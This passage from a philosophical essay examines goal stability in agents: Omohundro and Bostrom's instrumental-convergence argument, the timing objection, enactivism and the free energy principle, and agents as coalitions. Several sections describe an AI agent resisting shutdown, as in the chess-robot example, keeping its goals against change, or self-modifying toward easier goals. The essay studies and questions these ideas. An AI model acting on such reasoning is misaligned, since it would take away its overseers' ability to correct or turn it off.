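2. What the agent does later will depend on the goals it has then.
3. The agent can predict this and can influence which goals it will have.
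4. The agent chooses between actions by how well they serve the goal it has now.

The agent therefore has a reason to keep its goal, since a later version with a different goal would probably do less to achieve the current one. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about his paper, Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to want to burn them, it would spend its future working against what it values today. The argument applies only to final goals. Bostrom points out that an agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns more, as a driver changes her route when she hears that a road is closed.

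Omohundro also uses coherence arguments to claim that the goal will take the form of a utility function. The argument for protecting goals doesn't depend on this claim. For example, someone whose only aim is to keep a promise next week has a reason not to become someone who breaks promises, even if she can't rank every possible outcome.

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes a stronger version, which the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig examines. In this version, an agent that cares only about maximising its utility function will never choose an action that it predicts would alter the function. "Never" is too strong, because Omohundro and Bostrom both describe exceptions. An agent may have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming more compassionate. It may delete part of a complicated goal that takes a lot of storage and is unlikely to matter. It may also change its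 goal to influence others. Suppose a shopkeeper cares only about money and would rather pay off a vandal than go to court. If he could make himself value revenge, and let everyone know it, vandals might leave him alone and he would keep more money.

In each exception, the agent changes its goal because the change serves its previous goal, and it remains an agent afterwards. The argument therefore supports a prediction about what certain agents will do, but it doesn't show that agency requires a stable goal.

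### The timing objection

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. Instrumental rationality is taking suitable means to the goals one has, so an agent can't be irrational for neglecting a goal it has abandoned.

A discussion of the paper on LessWrong, a forum for writing about rationality and AI, includes a simplified version of one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and wakes up with no interest in the wall, so she never neglects the goal while she has it.

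A critic in the discussion replies that Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants a blue wall and knows she won't get one unless she keeps wanting it. Southan and colleagues anticipated this reply, and argue that keeping a goal is an unusual kind of means, because an agent that gives up a goal never fails at a goal it still has. The critic answers that an agent is irrational when it doesn't take the necessary means to its goal, which can happen well before any failure. This seems right, since someone who wants to go to a concert on Friday but knowingly lets ticket sales close on Monday makes her mistake on Monday.

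The philosopher John Broome proposed a requirement that makes the disagreement more exact. As *An alternative norm of intention consistency* presents it, if you intend an end, believe it won't come about without a certain means, and believe the means won't come about unless you now intend it, then rationality requires you to intend the means. The requirement concerns only the intentions and beliefs you have at a single time.

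On the first evening, Marian intends the wall to be blue and believes that this depends on her pressing the button. If she doesn't intend to press it, she violates Broome's requirement. But the requirement rules out only intending an end without intending the means, so she could also satisfy it by dropping her intention to have a blue wall. If she did this at the moment she decided against pressing the button, she would never violate the requirement. The timing objection therefore seems to fail when an agent neglects a goal she still holds, but it may succeed when she gives the goal up at once.

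Another possible reply is that an agent can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. Andreou (2023) discusses this idea, which comes from the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum. For example, a writer might have a good enough reason each day to put off her book, and so never write it. The idea gives Southan and colleagues' critics only limited help, because the writer wants to finish her book throughout the period, whereas Marian wants a blue wall only on the first day.

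Southan accepts in the discussion that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and says that the paper doesn't predict what agents will do. To make a prediction, we need to know how the agent evaluates the future. Commenters distinguish two formulas:

```
present goal throughout:      E[ Σ V_now(s_t) ]
goal held at each time:       E[ Σ V_t(s_t) ]
```

Here *s_t* is the state of the world at time *t*, *V* is its value under a given goal, and *E* is the average over possible outcomes. Suppose Marian has a 0.9 chance of finishing the wall if she keeps her goal. She could instead adopt the goal of leaving the wall alone, which she is certain to achieve. Success tomorrow has a value of 1, and failure has a value of 0.

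| How Marian evaluates the future | Keep the goal | Adopt the easier goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the goal she has now | 0.9 | 0 | She keeps it |
| By the goal she will have at the time | 0.9 | 1 | She changes it |
| By today's results only | 0 | 0 | She has no reason either way |

An agent that judges outcomes at each time by the goal it will have then has a reason to give itself the easiest possible goals. One commenter cites a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, "Hedonistic agents self-modify", that seems to describe this kind of agent. Other commenters suspect that Southan and colleagues have in mind an agent that considers only immediate results, but Southan denies that the argument depends on any particular way of evaluating outcomes.

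The fourth premise is therefore the crucial one, and it doesn't follow from having a goal. Some commenters disagree. One says that a goal must work like a desire, moving the agent to bring about what it wants, and that this desire would also stop the agent from abandoning the goal. But a desire can affect what someone does today without affecting how she evaluates her future desires. A smoker may want a cigarette very much and still welcome a treatment that would remove the craving.

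Another commenter expects developers to build AI systems that judge the future by their present goals. The commenter argues that people are roughly like this, that current systems seem to be a bit like it, and that nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that aren't. Southan finds this plausible but points out that it relies on facts about people and AI development, whereas the original argument was meant to apply to any rational agent.

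### Survival as a means and survival as a condition

A chess-playing robot can't win any more games once someone turns it off. Omohundro argues that it will therefore resist being turned off as a means to winning, even if its designers never gave it a desire to survive.

An agent has less reason to survive if something else can do its work. A program that can copy itself exactly has little reason to protect any one copy. Bostrom suggests that for such programs, keeping the same goal may matter more than keeping the same body or memories, and may even be a large part of what survival means.

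Definitions based on self-maintenance make survival a condition of agency, so a bacterium's survival doesn't have to serve a further goal. An exact copy in another pond doesn't help a starving bacterium, but a chess program might lose nothing if its owner deleted it and kept a copy.

The two kinds of self-preservation also give different results when goals change. Suppose a banker gives up all her ambitions and becomes a nun. Her metabolism continues, so Barandiaran and colleagues would have no reason to say that she had become a different agent. If we identified agents by their final goals, as Bostrom suggests we might for some software, we would have to say that she had.

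Even if agents preserve themselves by definition, we therefore can't conclude that they must preserve their goals. The self a bacterium preserves is a network of processes, whereas that of Bostrom's software agent may consist largely of its goals.

### One lasting aim

Self-maintenance provides a better argument for stability. On this view, every agent has one lasting aim, which is to remain itself. Whatever a bacterium is doing, it has the same norm, that its network of processes should continue, and it can't give up this norm and remain an agent. Keeping the norm requires no foresight, so the argument avoids the premises that caused trouble for Omohundro and Bostrom.

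The goal of preserving itself rules nothing out for an agent if "itself" can refer to anything the agent turns into. An agent that redefines itself could be said to keep this goal, since after each change it would still act to preserve whatever it had become. Similarly, a man who promises to stay true to himself commits to nothing if he counts any future version of himself as a success.

The aim also cannot be to stay exactly the same, since organisms grow, heal and learn. A more reasonable reading distinguishes an agent's organisation from its structure, the particular parts that realise the organisation at a given time. A tree can replace its leaves and add branches while remaining a self-maintaining network. On this reading, "itself" does specify something, because the tree fails if the network breaks down.

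However, the norm "remain viable" may not determine much about what the agent should do. The system in the previous section could survive only with between 2 and 8 units of a nutrient. Suppose it can grow a larger body that needs between 4 and 14 units, or turn into a dormant form that needs no more than 1. Growing would make a level of 3 fatal, and going dormant would make a level of 1 safe. What counts as meeting the norm therefore changes with the system's form, even though the norm stays the same.

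Similarly, an employee's only instruction might be to do what the current manager wants. That instruction never changes, but she may have to open a shop under one manager and close it under the next. We could call this a stable goal, but it would tell us little about her behaviour unless we also knew who was in charge.

The norm of self-maintenance also doesn't always determine whether the system should change its needs. Becoming dormant may be the only way to survive when food is short, but the system could survive in any of the three forms when food is plentiful. Self-maintenance therefore gives an agent a lasting standard, but what the agent must do to meet it depends on the form it takes.

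### Systems that change their own standards

Many organisms go through changes like these, and Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022) argue in *Laying down a forking path* that such change is central to agency. They call living systems historical, meaning that their past alters what is possible for them as well as which state they are in. The variables, constraints and laws needed to describe such a system can themselves change. Wing movements, for instance, are part of any good description of a butterfly but not of a caterpillar.

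Di Paolo and colleagues extend this to norms. A potter who works with different kinds of clay gradually learns how each should feel when it is ready. She develops new standards and notices differences she would once have ignored. They say the environment helps create these standards, as well as giving her information about how to meet the ones she already has.

Bostrom could reply that only the potter's subgoals have changed, because she wanted to make good pots all along. That may be so for many skills, but final goals can also change through practice. Someone might take up pottery to pay the rent and later spend her savings to keep making pots that nobody buys. Her new goal grew out of an activity she began for another reason, and she may never have wanted to acquire it.

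Di Paolo and colleagues argue from the historical character of life that enactivism conflicts with the free energy principle. The principle, as its supporters usually formulated it, assumes a steady state with fixed probabilities. They describe an adaptive act as "not a conservation, but a modulatory deviation from an existing tendency". A system heading towards the edge of its viability region has to change the conditions taking it there. They conclude that adaptivity is incompatible with remaining in a steady state.

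This argument seems too strong for simple cases. A bacterium changes how often it tumbles, but a modeller can treat the tumbling rate as another variable in a fixed rule. The bacterium can then tumble more or less often while the long-run probabilities stay the same. Barandiaran and colleagues had already admitted that a modeller can often turn a changing parameter into a variable.

The argument is stronger when a new kind of behaviour appears. Di Paolo and colleagues consider an infant who moves from crawling to walking. A model that predicts the muscle movements of crawling doesn't generate those of walking, although a modeller can describe the new pattern once it has formed. They also consider the reply that a person switches between several patterns of activity within one steady state that lasts a lifetime. This might describe someone who alternates between cooking and reading, but it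 treats even learning to drive as statistically routine.

Di Paolo and colleagues also discuss the reply that each pattern is steady for a while and the set of patterns can change. This allows for novelty, but then the steady state doesn't explain what happens during the transitions or which norms guide them. They call the conflict an incompatibility between the current theories and don't claim to have proved that no future version could resolve it.

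Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, reply that it is too soon to call the theories incompatible. They distinguish "mere" active inference, which applies even to coupled pendulums, from "adaptive" active inference, in which a system selects actions that minimise expected free energy. Their example of the adaptive kind is a simulation by Tschantz and colleagues in which an agent learns to move along a chemical gradient as bacteria do.

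Kiverstein and colleagues use metastability to answer the problem of history. A metastable system keeps forming and leaving patterns without settling into any of them. We can describe it as returning to certain states on average, even though it never stays in them. They think that systems capable of adaptive active inference will tend to behave this way, and that such systems can have the kind of history that shapes an agent's identity. They acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody has yet built the formal models.

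Metastability shows how a system can avoid settling into one pattern, but not how it can acquire new ones. Someone might switch between the same five hobbies for years and never take up a sixth. If a metastable system only moves between patterns that its rules already contain, Di Paolo and colleagues' objection about learning to drive still applies. A successful model would have to show how the set of patterns can grow.

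Neither Kiverstein and colleagues nor Di Paolo and colleagues expect an agent to keep a fixed set of norms throughout its life. Kiverstein and colleagues say that an organism can have a "plastic identity", shaped by its history of acting and being acted upon. The two groups disagree mainly about whether the free energy principle can describe such an identity.

### Moving boundaries and fixed rules

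An agent's boundary, like its norms, can change. Andy Clark (2017) considered insects that undergo metamorphosis, which are puzzling if an organism is thought to keep itself within a fixed range of states behind a fixed Markov blanket. A caterpillar breaks down much of its own body in the pupa, and the butterfly that emerges has different organs and eats different food. According to Di Paolo and colleagues, Clark suggests treating the whole life cycle as the organism's way of minimising free energy, and recognises in a footnote that this challenges the assumption of a steady state.

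It is easier to say that the insect has one aim if we consider its whole life cycle. The caterpillar isn't failing when its body breaks down, because this is a normal stage in the cycle. But we can identify the cycle only because many earlier insects have gone through the same stages. The banker who became a nun wasn't following such a cycle, so we can't use earlier cases to determine what she was supposed to become.

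Di Paolo and colleagues argue that the line between an organism and its surroundings needn't coincide with its skin. They mention insects that carry a bubble of air underwater and take oxygen from it, and the layer of warm air around a mammal's fur. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm for finding Markov blankets can follow a boundary as it moves, but it only locates the object. An object's goals and its boundary could each change while the other stayed the same.

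The version of the free energy principle that considers whole histories doesn't assume a steady state, so it may seem to handle these changes better. But it still needs a rule that gives the probability of each history. In Friston and colleagues' equation, the flow *f(x)* depends on the present state *x*, not on time. The states must also remain divided into internal, external, sensory and active ones throughout the interval studied.

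A room shows why the rule matters. Suppose we check its temperature every hour, and it tends to lose half of any excess warmth between readings, with random disturbances that have a standard deviation of one degree. The surprisal of a history is then:

```
surprisal = Σ (actual change − expected change)² / 2 + constant
```

If the room starts 4 degrees too warm, the most probable history is 4, 2, 1. The changes in the history 4, 5, 6 differ from the expected ones by 3 and 3.5 degrees, so its surprisal is about 10.6 higher. If the heater is instead stuck on and adds one degree an hour, whatever the temperature, 4, 5, 6 is the most probable history, and the surprisal of 4, 2, 1 is 6.5 higher.

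To score a history in which the heater jams halfway through, we have to say when the rule changed, or add a variable for the heater's state and write a larger rule that covers both conditions. The calculation can then handle the change, but only because we have supplied a rule for the whole history. The same is true of an organism. The mathematics can describe an agent whose temperature, size or behaviour changes over time, but it assumes a fixed rule, so it can't show that agents have stable dynamics, let alone stable goals.

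### Values that depend on the situation

People often seem to act on different values in different situations. A woman may be honest at work and bluff at poker. The LessWrong essay *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023) rejects the idea that capable agents will naturally develop a single fixed final goal. It treats values as influences on decisions, with different ones active in different contexts.

A goal can depend on context and still be stable. The woman may follow one lasting rule, which is to be honest except in games where everyone expects bluffing. Her goals are unstable only if the rule changes, for example if years of poker make her more willing to deceive her colleagues. Someone who watched her at work and at the card table for only a week couldn't tell whether the rule was changing.

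An agent with context-dependent values might also protect some of them. At work, the woman might worry about the effect of poker and ask a friend to keep her away from the game, then ignore the friend at the card table. In each context, she would try to shape the future according to the values she held there, as Omohundro and Bostrom's argument predicts, but she might never settle on one set of values.

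In *Towards a Scale-Free Theory of Intelligent Agency* (2025), Richard Ngo develops the idea that an agent may be a coalition of smaller agents with their own goals. He hopes that the same theory could apply to both the parts of a person's mind and groups of people. A coalition needs a decision procedure that its members have no incentive to manipulate.

Adding up what the members want doesn't meet this condition. Suppose one part of someone's mind gives a walk 6 points and a film 4, while another gives the walk 4 and the film 7. The film wins by 11 to 10. If the first part exaggerated and gave the walk 10 points, the walk would win by 14 to 11. The members would do better with a procedure that didn't reward exaggeration, such as taking turns to choose.

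A coalition's goals can change when members join, leave or gain influence, even if every member's own goals stay the same. Members may want to protect their influence, but they needn't agree on a goal that the whole coalition should protect. The coalition's procedure may stay the same while its goals change, as when a town council keeps the same voting rules but its policies change after every election.

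Treating an agent as a coalition of smaller agents gives us a way to understand an agent without a stable goal, but it doesn't replace a minimal definition of agency. If every agent were such a coalition, the explanation would never end. Some agents must therefore not be made of other agents, and we would still need to say what makes them agents.
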